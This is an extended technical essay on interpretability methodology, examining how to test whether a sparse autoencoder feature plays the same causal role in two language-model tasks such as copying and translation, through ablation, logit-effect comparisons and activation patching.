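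One of their toy examples shows how this can happen. A model contains two numbers that are always equal, and its later layers use only the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone has no effect. Ordinary prompts could not reveal this, because the two numbers never differ on them. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary prompts carry no information about how the output responds to changes that never occur among those prompts. In their evaluation, no group of comparable prompts had more than eleven members, and eleven prompts can differ from each other along at most ten directions, out of many thousands.

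Averages cause a further problem. For a small change at one position, the mean effect of zero ablation is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}[z\,g] = -\,\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[g] - \mathrm{Cov}(z, g)$$

where $z$ is the feature's activation and $g$ is the slope of the output with respect to it. Suppose the feature has an activation of 4 on half the prompts, where the slope is 0, and an activation of 0 on the other half, where the slope is 1. Multiplying the averages predicts an effect of −1, but the true effect is zero on every prompt. The covariance was the larger of the two terms for 17 to 52 percent of the features that the statistical method had chosen, depending on the model. A feature can therefore have the same average activation in copying and translation, and the output can be equally sensitive to it on average, without the ablations having the same effect.

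The study covers one layer per model, and its Llama results rest on only 23 feature-task combinations. It also examines each task separately, so it doesn't measure how often a co-active feature matters in both. But if even a fitted slope can't predict a feature's effect within one task, knowing that the feature is active in two tasks is a poor substitute for intervening on it.

### Garden-path sentences

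Hanna and Mueller tested two tasks that seem bound to share features and found little sign that they do. They studied garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation. In "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the boy seems to feed the chicken, until "smiled" shows that somebody fed the chicken to him.

The first task was to continue an unfinished sentence, such as "After the politician signed the bill". Continuing with a comma implies that the politician signed the bill, while continuing with "was" implies that "the bill" begins a new clause. Other sentences began like "The guitarist knew the song", where "was" implies that he knew something about the song. The second task was to answer yes-or-no questions about the completed sentences, such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?"

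Using the gradient method on Gemma 2 2B, Hanna and Mueller found about 180 features that mattered for the continuation of each sentence type. Some responded to grammatical subjects and others to objects. Setting these features to high values or to zero changed the model's preferred continuation in the expected direction, while doing the same to an equal number of random features did not. This is good evidence that the features affect how the model continues the sentence.

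A model that reads from left to right processes a sentence before it reaches a question that follows, so many of the same features should be active on the sentence's words in both tasks. To test whether the model used these features to answer, the experimenters repeated the gradient search on the questions and compared the two sets of important features. The IoU was 0 for the guitarist type and 0.2 percent for the politician type. The features that mattered most for the questions had little to do with grammar. They promoted "Yes" or "No", and some were active on phrases like "Of course".

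They also changed the sentence features while the model answered the questions. In one version, they ablated the ten features that most favoured the correct reading, then the ten that most favoured the misleading one. Accuracy on the guitarist type stayed at 83.3 percent both times. On the politician type, it stayed at 70.9 percent in one case and rose to 72.9 in the other. Each type had 24 sentences with two questions each, so the rise amounts to one question out of 48.

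This looks like the second row of the table, where a feature matters in one task but not in the other, but I wouldn't take it as proof that the two tasks share nothing. When Hanna and Mueller ablated everything outside their selected features, except in the earliest layers, only 7 percent of the model's normal preference remained in the guitarist type and 23 percent in the politician type. Most of what produces the continuation therefore lies outside the features they tested, and answering the questions may depend on some of it.

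A third type of sentence ("The woman brought the mail") gave an awkward result. Ablating its ten features for the misleading reading raised accuracy on the politician questions from 70.9 to 79.2 percent. Ablating its ten features for the correct reading lowered accuracy to 60.4 percent according to the paper's table, though the text calls this an increase too. If the table is right, both changes are in the direction we would expect if the model used such features to answer. But they amount to only four and five questions, so they could be chance.

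### When ablation hides a real role

A "no" in the table can also mean that another part of the model compensated for the ablated feature. *The Hydra Effect (2023)* reported that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training and might be expected to teach it to work without them.

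Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for individual attention heads. They began with a head's direct effect, the amount that its own output adds to the correct token's logit without the help of later layers. They then ablated the head and compared the change in the logit with the change in the direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

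Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the measured drop is less than half of what the head contributed. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost contribution, so the correct answer became more likely after the ablation.

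One cause is that later neurons partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Self-repair could easily make a feature seem to matter more in one task than in another. Rushing and Nanda remark, on anecdotal evidence, that the two kinds of head in the copying circuit described earlier don't seem to undergo self-repair. If translation depends on components that do, a feature could contribute equally to both tasks, yet ablating it could have a large effect on copying and a small one on translation. They measured self-repair in attention heads, so the amount may differ for autoencoder features, but later layers could also compensate for any feature before the last layer.

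To check whether later components compensate for an ablated feature, an experimenter can compare the feature's direct effect with its total effect in each task. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation. She can also hold later components at their original values during the ablation to see which of them were compensating.

Joint ablation deals with the case where two features can stand in for each other. Suppose later layers need either feature $i$ or feature $j$, and each is enough without the other. Ablating either one changes nothing, while ablating both lowers the logit difference by, say, 2. The interaction

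$$\text{IE}(i,j) - \text{IE}(i) - \text{IE}(j)$$

is then −2, and testing the features one at a time would have missed both. Absorption and splitting make such cases likely, since they spread one piece of information over several features. Marks and colleagues could destroy a small model's ability to match verbs to their subjects by ablating a few parts of their feature circuits together, whereas it took hundreds of neurons to do the same.

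The stand-in for feature $j$ may differ between translation and copying, so the experimenter has to look for it in each task. She also needs to compare the effect of ablating the set with $j$ to the effect of ablating it without $j$. Otherwise she has shown only that the set matters, and $j$ may have contributed nothing.

### When ablation creates a false role

Ablation can put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, and the resulting damage, or improvement, says little about the feature's normal work. Rushing and Nanda traced one such effect to the rescaling just before the logits. The model divides its final vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. If the component affects the logits only through its own output, the correct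 token's logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the logit is 15 and the component contributes 0.5 of it. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, ablation changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling hides more than half of the contribution. If $S/S'$ is 1.05, the change is about +0.23, and the component appears to have been lowering the logit.

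They saw such reversals with zero ablation. For one head, on the tokens where it contributed most, rescaling amplified the logits in 91 percent of cases with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. They roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping $S$ at its original value. Checking accuracy also helps, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which token has the highest logit.

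Turning features up can cause similar confusion. When Hanna and Mueller set some features to 100 and others to zero on the guitarist sentences, the preference between a full stop and "was" reversed as they had hoped. But the full stop had a probability of only 0.004, and "was" had a probability of about one in a billion. They acknowledge that other words had probably become more likely than either. Someone who compared only these two tokens might conclude that the model had switched to the other reading, when it was no longer likely to produce either one.

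Matched controls show how much damage ablating a similarly active feature does. Suppose feature $j$ has an activation of about 4 on most copying prompts. The experimenter picks 100 other features that are about as active on the same prompts, ablates each in the same way, and records the change in logit difference. If ablating $j$ lowers the logit difference by 1.2 and only two of the controls have as large an effect, she has good reason to think that $j$ in particular matters for copying. She needs a new set of controls for translation, because $j$ and the other features may have different activations there. When she ablates several features together, each control should be a random set of the same size.

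Controls that match only the number of features are often too easy to beat. Most features are at zero on any given word, so setting a random one to zero usually changes nothing. Hanna and Mueller describe controls of this kind, but they also turned random features up, a more demanding comparison.

Even a well-matched control doesn't rule out the possibility that every task depends on the feature. The experimenter can test for this by adding a third task that should not depend on it, such as the prompt with the repetitive layout but nothing to retrieve. If ablating the feature harms that task as much as the other two, premise 2 is true of copying and translation, but the result gives no reason to link those two in particular.

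### What the reconstruction error contributes

Adding the error $\varepsilon$ back prevents one mistake, but it can also make the feature seem less important than the information it represents. The error may contain some of that information, which ablating the feature would leave intact for later layers to use.

Marks and colleagues treat the error as another part of the model that they can include in a circuit or ablate. Ablating the errors of the autoencoders on the residual stream severely disrupted the model, and no circuit of features could make up for the loss. Ablating the errors at the outputs of attention layers and MLPs had less effect. Evidently the errors contained information that the model needed. In the verb experiments, however, ablating a few parts of the circuit destroyed performance even with every error left in place, so the errors alone were not enough for the task.

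An experimenter comparing copying with translation can ablate the autoencoder's reconstruction error in each task and report the effect beside that of ablating the feature. If ablating the error has a much larger effect in translation than in copying, a weak effect from ablating the feature there is poor evidence that the model translates without using the feature's information. Repeating the ablations with an autoencoder that has a smaller error would help settle the question.

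## Whether the feature has the same effect in both tasks

Suppose ablation shows that a feature matters for both copying and translation. Premise 3 also requires that the feature do the same thing in both. Equal drops in accuracy can result from different changes in the logits, so the experimenter has to compare the logit changes directly.

### Why a fixed direction can have different effects

Ablating feature $j$ subtracts $z_j d_j$ from the residual stream, and $d_j$ is the same vector on every prompt. But the model computes its logits only after the later layers have processed the result. Let $\phi^{(c)}(h)$ be the logits that the rest of the model produces from $h$ when everything else about prompt $c$ stays fixed. The feature's effect on that prompt is

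$$e^{(c)} = \phi^{(c)}(h) - \phi^{(c)}(h - z_j d_j)$$

The feature's effect on the logits is a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, about 256,000 entries for Gemma 2. A positive entry means the feature raises that token's logit. For a small activation $z_j$, the effect is roughly $z_j J^{(c)} d_j$, where $J^{(c)}$ is the matrix of slopes of the logits with respect to $h$. The feature's direction $d_j$ is the same in both tasks, but $J^{(c)}$ changes with the prompt even though the model's weights are fixed.

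One part of the effect keeps its direction. Unless a later layer cancels $d_j$, it stays in the residual stream until the end, where the model rescales it and multiplies it by the output matrix, so this part raises the same tokens on every prompt. It can be large. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) used the output matrix to predict which token each feature should raise most, then removed the feature on the prompt that activates it most strongly. Across 16 sets of features, the median change in that token's logit ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for control features with directions of similar length, active at the same position. The paper tested each feature on only one prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the effect is the same on others.

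The rest of the effect passes through later layers, where attention can change it completely. An attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it can attend to, then copies information mainly from the positions whose keys best match the query. Suppose the feature's direction adds something to the query that matches the key of whichever word followed the repeated sequence. The feature then changes the query in the same way on two copying prompts, but the head copies information from "enlarged" on one and from a different word on the other.

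MLPs also make the feature's effect vary between tasks, because their units have thresholds. In the earlier example, the feature switches a unit on in one task but not in the other. Normalisation mostly changes the size of the effect.

### Comparing two effects

The usual measure of whether two effects point the same way is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(e, e') = \frac{e \cdot e'}{\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert e' \rVert}$$

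The cosine similarity between the feature's effects on the logits in the two tasks is 1 if the effects change all the logits in the same proportions, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Before comparing raw logit changes, the experimenter should subtract the average change from each effect, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Many very small changes can also outweigh the important ones. Suppose a feature raises the answer's logit by 3 and moves 200,000 other logits up or down by 0.01 each, in the same pattern on every prompt. The small changes contribute 20 to the effect's squared length, and the answer contributes 9. The effects on two prompts with different answers would then have a cosine of 20/29, or 0.69, even though the feature mainly raises the logit of a different token in each. Comparing only tokens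 with reasonably high probability under the model reduces this problem.

A cosine between two tasks also means little without the cosines within each task. Here are two invented cases:

| | Between copying prompts | Between translation prompts | Between the two tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered effects | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Consistent effects | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

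The average cosine between the two tasks is 0.22 in both cases. When the effects are scattered, the feature's effect on a copying prompt is almost as similar to its effect on a translation prompt as to its effect on another copying prompt. The feature reliably does one thing in copying and another in translation when its effects are consistent within each task.

The last column divides the cosine between the tasks by the geometric mean of the cosines within them:

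$$\frac{C_{AB}}{\sqrt{C_A\,C_B}}$$

If the experimenter first scales every effect to length 1, this ratio estimates the cosine between the two tasks' average directions. In the first row the ratio is 0.80, so the average directions agree well. But the copying prompts have an average cosine of only 0.30, so their common direction accounts for about 30 percent of a typical effect's squared length, and the rest lies in other directions. If the cosines within a task are close to zero, the ratio is too unstable to use.

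The choice of answers can distort all these numbers. If every copying prompt ends in "enlarged" and every translation prompt ends in "Apfel", the effects could be consistent within each task and different between tasks merely because the answers differ. To avoid this, the experimenter can also write copying prompts whose correct continuations are "Apfel" and the other German words. She can then compare pairs of prompts that share an answer but not a task with pairs that share a task but not an answer. If sharing an answer makes the effects similar and sharing a task makes little difference, the feature probably promotes the correct answer in both tasks.

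Cosine similarity ignores size, and a feature that raises the answer by 3 in one task and by 0.1 in the other hardly has the same effect in both. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used a measure that is sensitive to both size and direction. Li worked with models that process images, and trained several autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points. For each pair of matching features in two autoencoders, Li ablated one and then, separately, the other, and compared the effects $e$ and $e'$ on the model's output over the same images:

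$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert e' - e \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert e \rVert^2}$$

A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. An effect in exactly the right direction but half the size only just passes. If the two effects have a cosine of $c$, the lowest possible error is $1 - c^2$, so a pair with a cosine below about 0.87 fails whatever the sizes of the effects.

Between 12 and 70 percent of the matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches. Li also made copies of each autoencoder that kept every feature's direction but swapped the rules for when the features are active. Again no pair passed, even though each feature had a partner with an identical direction.

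An experimenter comparing copying with translation can't match effects prompt by prompt as Li matched them image by image. She can instead apply the formula to average effects, or to pairs of prompts with the same answer. Before comparing the tasks, she should split the copying prompts into two halves and calculate the error between them. If the effects differ between the halves, a difference between copying and translation isn't informative.

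### Raising "apple" and raising "car"

Even a careful comparison of logits can miss an effect that is the same in an obvious sense. Imagine a feature that belongs to a copying mechanism. On a prompt where the model has to repeat "apple", the feature raises the logit of "apple" by 3 and changes nothing else. On a prompt where the model has to repeat "car", it raises "car" by 3. If the entries for "apple" and "car" come first, the effects are

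$$e = (3, 0, 0, \ldots), \qquad e' = (0, 3, 0, \ldots)$$

The feature raises the copied token by 3 on both prompts. But the product of the two effects is 0, so their cosine is 0, and by this measure they have nothing in common.

The analyst can show the similarity by replacing the one entry per token with three entries: one for the token being copied, one for the other words in the prompt, and one for the rest of the vocabulary. Both effects are then $(3, 0, 0)$, with a cosine of 1. Only the description of the effect has changed, not the model or the measurements.

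Whether two effects count as the same depends on how they are described, and the right description depends on the analyst's goal. An analyst who wants to stop the model from producing the word "apple" should list changes by token, because for that purpose the feature does different things on the two prompts. If the goal is to explain copying, the analyst should list changes by each token's role in the prompt.

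Descriptions at this level are common in computer science. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give the example of a small neural network that carries out a simple circuit. One step of the circuit checks whether two inputs are equal, and two units in the network do this together. Both units are at zero if the inputs are equal, and one is above zero if they aren't. The circuit treats 3 and 7 the same way, because any value above zero means "not equal". Geiger, Harding and Icard also require the description to hold under intervention. If an experimenter changes the units and then translates the result into the circuit's terms, it must match the result of making the corresponding change in the circuit.

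### How loose a description may be

Premise 3 can look too easy to satisfy if the analyst may choose the description. A vague description such as "changes the logits" is true of any two effects that matter at all. An analyst can also cheat with a very detailed description that lists both effects, such as "raises 'apple' on Monday's prompt and 'car' on Tuesday's." She could write a similar list for any pair of effects, however different.

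Philosophers have long debated a version of this problem. On an early account, a physical system runs a program if some mapping takes its states to the program's states in the right order. Critics replied that this claim becomes trivial if the mapping can be chosen freely enough. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose mappings likewise allow too many claims about what a model's internal states represent.

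Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm in a way that passes every test of the kind Geiger and colleagues describe. They also trained such mappings on language models for sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". To test a mapping, they swapped internal activity between runs and counted how often the answer changed as the algorithm predicted. With a sufficiently complex mapping, the answer changed as predicted every time, even in untrained models with random weights.

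The mapping generalised to ordinary held-out examples but failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. This suggests that a description of a feature's effect has to predict the effect on prompts that are new in a relevant way. For a copying feature, the analyst should test the description on words and layouts she didn't use when writing it.

Li's error formula can serve as a score, with the predicted effect in place of $e'$. A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting no effect at all scores 1. Suppose that on a new prompt the feature raises the copied token by 2.5 and one other token by 1. The description "raises the token being copied by 3" has an error of

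$$\frac{0.5^2 + 1^2}{2.5^2 + 1^2} = 0.17$$

The description "raises 'apple' by 3" scores 2.24 on the same prompt, worse than predicting no change. "Changes the logits" and a list of old prompts can't be scored, because neither predicts a particular change.

The constraint is harder to meet with two tasks. "Raises the token being copied" doesn't cover translation, because "Apfel" appears nowhere in the prompt. The analyst could widen the description to "raises the token that completes the pattern in the prompt". This covers both tasks, but it also implies that the feature, when active, raises the right answer on antonym and past-tense prompts. If it doesn't, the description is wrong or needs a limit. She could restrict it to copying and translation, but unless she has an independent reason for the limit, she has only combined two separate descriptions.

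A fair test is to describe the feature's effect using only copying prompts, predict its effect on translation prompts from that description, and then repeat the test with the tasks swapped. If the predictions are about as accurate on the other task as on new prompts from the original task, the feature has the same effect in both tasks under that description.

Researchers can automate part of this comparison. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a score for explanations of what a feature causes. The model writes text with and without an intervention on the feature, and a second language model estimates how likely the explanation is, given each text. The score is the average increase in the explanation's log-probability when the text comes from the altered model. A very strong intervention can get a high score just by making the model produce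 the same output every time, so the paper also measures how much each intervention changes the model's predictions. Scores from two tasks are comparable only if the interventions are about equally strong in both.

### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues measured how a feature's effects vary between prompts. Borrowing a distinction from programming, they call a feature value-like if it is tied to fixed information and pointer-like if it supports an operation on the prompt's contents. A feature that raises "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another would be pointer-like.

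The kind of task doesn't determine which kind of feature an analyst will find. In sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, the model has to repeat a name from the prompt. A pointer seems suited to this task, but the features that *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines in layer 9 of GPT-2 each respond to one particular name. Removing such a feature reduced the logit difference by 0.67 on average when the correct answer was the name it responds to, and had essentially no effect otherwise. "Supports this name" therefore predicts quite well where the feature has an effect. However, these features account for only a small part of the model's ability. Ablating 15 of them lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98.4 percent of the prompts correctly.

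A value-like feature can also affect the logits differently in different tasks. A feature that represents China should favour "Beijing" when the question is about the capital and the name of the currency when the question is about money. An analyst who listed the logit changes by token would call these effects different, though in both tasks the feature supplies the later layers with the same country.

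### How effects vary within a task

Hoang and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B with autoencoders trained on the residual stream after layer 12. They compared three types, each with about 65,000 features. ReLU is the standard design, TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, and Matryoshka Batch TopK learns features at several levels of detail.

Besides copying and translation, the researchers used three tasks. In Word Content, the prompt assigns a label to each set of trigger words, such as the label "find" for the words "produce" and "smell", and the model has to give the label when those words appear among others. PrOntoQA uses made-up rules like "Every storpist is a stopin". In RAVEL, the model has to name a city's country. They treat copying, Word Content and PrOntoQA as pointer-like tasks, RAVEL as value-like and translation as a mixture, because it needs both the pattern in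 the prompt and a learned vocabulary.

They chose features for the four in-context tasks by how regularly the features were active, so each choice rests on premise 1. For RAVEL, they instead used interventions to search for a small set of features that could make the model answer "Japan" for Paris when they replaced those features' values with those from a prompt about Tokyo.

Some features recurred across the in-context tasks. The highest IoU was 0.40, between copying and Word Content with the TopK autoencoder. Those sets contained five and nine features, so they must have shared four. The highest IoU was 0.36 for Matryoshka and 0.13 for ReLU. None of the features from the in-context tasks was in the RAVEL set for the same autoencoder.

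They then ablated each task's whole set at the last token, using only prompts that the model had answered correctly. Each control was a set of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly its features were active. These are the results for TopK:

| Task | Features ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after control ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Word Content | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
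| PrOntoQA | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Ablating the selected sets reduced performance more than the average control did in all twelve combinations of task and autoencoder, though the drop was only 4.3 points for copying with ReLU. This is strong evidence that the sets matter, but weaker evidence about the shared features, because the researchers ablated each set as a whole. Four of the nine Word Content features were also in the copying set, but the other five may have caused most of the fall to 18.4 percent.

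In the next step, which they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, they examined one feature at a time. They took up to 64 prompts on which the feature was active, removed it from each, and recorded the change in all the logits. The runs with and without the feature both used the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activity, so the difference between them didn't include reconstruction error. They scaled each effect to length 1 and calculated the cosine between every pair.

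A feature counts as having one stable direction if the average cosine is at least 0.80. Otherwise, the procedure checks for more complicated patterns. The effects might lie along one line but with opposite signs on different prompts, or fall into a few distinct groups. They might also stay within a space of two to eight dimensions, or vary in a few dimensions around a common average. Effects count as diffuse if there is evidence that they spread over many dimensions, and a feature that fits none of these categories has an undefined geometry.

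The table gives the results for features with enough usable prompts. The "low-dimensional" row combines several of the researchers' categories.

| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like, all autoencoders | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stable direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Low-dimensional | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Opposite signs or distinct groups | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
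| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Total | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

The pointer-like column includes the translation features. Its total of 239 is the number of selections, so a feature chosen for two tasks counts twice. Of the 80 selections with a defined pattern, 74 were diffuse. None of the 14 selections for copying or the 57 for translation had a stable direction or a low-dimensional pattern.

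Low-dimensional effects were more common among value-like features, at 14.0 percent for ReLU, 36.3 percent for TopK and 30.3 percent for Matryoshka. A single stable direction was rare in both groups, appearing in 3 of 239 pointer-like selections and 25 of 10,632 value-like features. The rate was slightly higher among pointer-like selections, but three cases are too few to support a comparison.

These results are good evidence against assuming that a feature changes the logits in the same way wherever it is active. They are much weaker evidence about whether pointer-like features have a consistent role. Across 64 prompts with 64 different answers, a perfect copying feature might raise the correct answer's logit by 3 each time and change nothing else. Every pair of effects would then have a cosine of 0, and the best eight-dimensional space would capture only 8/64, or 12.5 percent, of the total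 squared length, far below the 90 percent that the procedure requires. The effects would spread over 64 dimensions even though one simple rule predicts all of them. The researchers suggest that the effects are diffuse because the answers change between prompts. This is plausible, but a feature with erratic effects would produce much the same pattern. Measuring the change in the correct answer's logit on each prompt would help to distinguish the two.

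The difference between the two groups also calls for some caution because the researchers selected the groups by different methods. The same answers may also have recurred more often in the questions about countries than in the copying prompts, and that alone would make the effects less scattered.

Most importantly for premise 3, Hoang and colleagues compare a feature's effects only within each task. One of their plots marks the features shared by all four in-context tasks, but they don't report the cosine between one feature's effects in two different tasks. So the study doesn't show whether the four TopK features common to copying and Word Content have the same effect in both.

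Two of the three pointer-like selections with a stable direction come from the Matryoshka autoencoder, one for Word Content and one for PrOntoQA. The reported overlap implies that the sets they come from share eight features, so the two selections might be the same feature. If they are, the missing comparison of that feature's direction in the two tasks would be a simple test of premise 3.

The study has other considerable limits. It covers one model at one layer and at most 64 prompts per feature, and about two thirds of the pointer-like selections have no defined pattern. Another 8,750 value-like features had too few usable effects to analyse. The researchers measured effects only on the final logits, and they point out that a feature whose effects look diffuse there might still have a simple effect on the layers just after it.

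### The same effect by different routes

A feature can also have the same effect on the logits in both tasks but produce it through different mechanisms. Suppose a copying prompt and a translation prompt both have the answer "Apfel". In copying, the feature might strengthen an attention head that finds the earlier "Apfel", while in translation it might strengthen an MLP that stores German vocabulary. If the feature raises the "Apfel" logit by 2 in both cases and changes no other logit, the cosine between the effects is 1, even though only the copying effect depends on "Apfel" having appeared earlier in the prompt.

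To detect such differences, the experimenter can also compare effects on intermediate features. She applies a second autoencoder at a later layer, runs the model with and without the original feature, and records how much each later feature changes. Suppose one later feature tracks matches with earlier text and another tracks German vocabulary. Removing the original feature might lower the first by 4 in copying and the second by 4 in translation. The intermediate effects are then $(-4, 0)$ in copying and $(0, -4)$ in translation, with a cosine of 0, although the effects on the logits are identical.

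Intermediate effects can also be similar across tasks when the effects on the logits differ. In the "apple" and "car" example, removing the feature might weaken the same later "copy this word" feature on both prompts, so the intermediate effects would match. The cosines within each task are again the reference for the comparison between tasks.

In real models, a feature with a larger effect on later layers can have a smaller effect on the output. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features at different depths, each tied to a single word, and measured both the change in that word's logit and the disruption to predictions read from later layers. With one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, ablation in the first quarter of the layers lowered the logit by an average of 0.006, compared with 0.182 in the last quarter. Ablating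 the early features disrupted the later-layer predictions about 16 times as much as ablating the late ones.

Early features have more layers after them to disrupt, which accounts for some of that difference. The comparison still shows that a small change in the logits can accompany a large change in the layers between the feature and the output, which an experimenter who looked only at the output would miss. It isn't an example of one feature producing the same result in two ways, because Cho and colleagues compared different features, and their effects on the logits were far from equal.

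Identical intermediate effects will look different if the later autoencoder represents one thing with different features in the two tasks, because of splitting or absorption. Comparing the raw change in the residual stream as well can help catch this. If she measures only at the last position of one layer, she can also miss an effect at an earlier token that reaches the answer by another route. Even if the same later features change in both tasks, different attention heads may have carried the signal to them, which path patching can test.

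## Whether the feature's activation can be exchanged between tasks: patching

Ablation and the comparisons of logit changes treat copying and translation separately. Patching connects the two tasks directly. An experimenter runs the model on a copying prompt, saves the feature's activation, and inserts it into a run on a translation prompt. If the feature has the same role in both tasks, the activation from copying should change the translation in a way she can predict.

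### The exchange test

Call the copying prompt the donor and the translation prompt the recipient. If the feature's activation is $z_j^{D}$ in the donor run and $z_j^{R}$ in the recipient run, the patch changes the recipient's residual stream to

$$h'_R = h_R + (z_j^{D} - z_j^{R})\, d_j$$

Since $d_j$ is the same in both runs, patching one feature transfers only a single number from donor to recipient. If the feature's activation is 4 in both, the patch changes nothing, even if the feature plays different roles in the two tasks. If the activation is 4 in the donor and 1 in the recipient, the patch is the same as setting the recipient's activation to 4 by hand. Patching a single feature is therefore informative only if its activation varies between donor prompts in a way that should change the recipient's answer. Patching a group of features is usually more useful because a pattern of activations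 can carry much more information than one number.

Suppose the experimenter patches a group of features at the last token. The donor's answer is "enlarged" and the recipient's is "Apfel". The group might have any of these roles in both tasks:

| Supposed role of the group | Predicted answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| It carries the word that the model is about to produce | "enlarged" |
| It carries the meaning of that word, before the model settles on a language | "vergrößert", the German for "enlarged" |
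| It marks the point where an answer is due | "Apfel", as before |

She has to choose her prediction before the run, because afterwards she could present any of these outcomes as evidence of a shared role. The last prediction is also awkward to test, since a failed patch would also produce no change.

Two controls make the result easier to interpret. The first is a donor from the recipient's own task, such as a translation prompt that asks for the German for "dog". If the group carries the answer's meaning, this patch should produce "Hund". If it doesn't, the group probably doesn't carry that meaning at that point in the model, and a failure with the copying donor isn't evidence about sharing. The second control is an unrelated donor, such as ordinary prose on which the features are about as active. It shows how often the predicted answer appears when the patch merely disturbs the model.

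The experimenter can combine the three results into one number:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{s_{\text{other task}} - s_{\text{unrelated}}}{s_{\text{same task}} - s_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of patches that produce the predicted answer. If $s$ is 45 percent with copying donors, 75 percent with translation donors and 5 percent with unrelated donors, the transfer is (45 − 5)/(75 − 5), or 0.57. She should then repeat the test with translation as the donor and copying as the recipient, because success in one direction doesn't guarantee success in the other.

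### Months and sums

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in both directions on Llama 3.1 8B to find out how the model answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model might step around a circle of twelve months, or it might treat August as 8, work out that 6 + 8 = 14, and convert 14 to February. In the second case, it could be using the same addition mechanism as for the prompt "6+8=".

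If this idea is right, patching the sum from "6+8=" into any month question should make the model answer "February", and patching the sum from "six months after August" into any addition prompt should make it answer "14".

Feucht and colleagues patched subspaces of the residual stream, each spanned by a small set of directions, instead of autoencoder features. They found these subspaces with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace so that patching it changes the model's answer in a specified way. The best subspaces had eight dimensions for months and weekdays, and sixteen for hours and addition. They trained each subspace on only one task, so the training did not reward transfer between tasks.

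At layer 18, patching from addition into questions about months, weekdays or hours produced the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time. For months, this was about as often as the model answers correctly without a patch. Patching from months into addition gave the predicted sum over 60 percent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the patch leaves the hundreds digit undetermined because the model never needs it for months.

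The second direction is more informative because it shows that the patched activity represents the sum rather than the month. The patch never raised the probability of any month on the addition prompt, whereas activity carrying the finished answer should have made "February" more likely. The patch also distinguished month questions whose sums were 3 and 15, although both lead to March. When the model gave the wrong month, as it did for "twenty months after October", the patch still produced the correct sum (30 in this case) 63 percent of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

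Ablations support the same interpretation. Zeroing 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18 reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86 percent. These 28 included all the neurons that Feucht and colleagues selected for months and weekdays, and all but one of those they selected for hours. They ignored the one exception.

This is good evidence that the tasks share an addition step, but the researchers did not study how the model converts 14 to February, a step that "6+8=" doesn't involve. They also tested only one model, and only questions that go forward in time.

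### Path patching

An exchange test that measures only the answer can't show which later parts of the model used the patched activation. Path patching can, by letting a change in one part, the sender, reach only one later part, the receiver. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe it as four forward passes, or complete runs of the model:

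1. Run the donor prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the recipient prompt and save every activation.
3. Run the recipient prompt again with the sender set to its value from the donor. Hold all later parts at their values from the second pass, except the receiver, which computes a new output from its altered input. Save that output.
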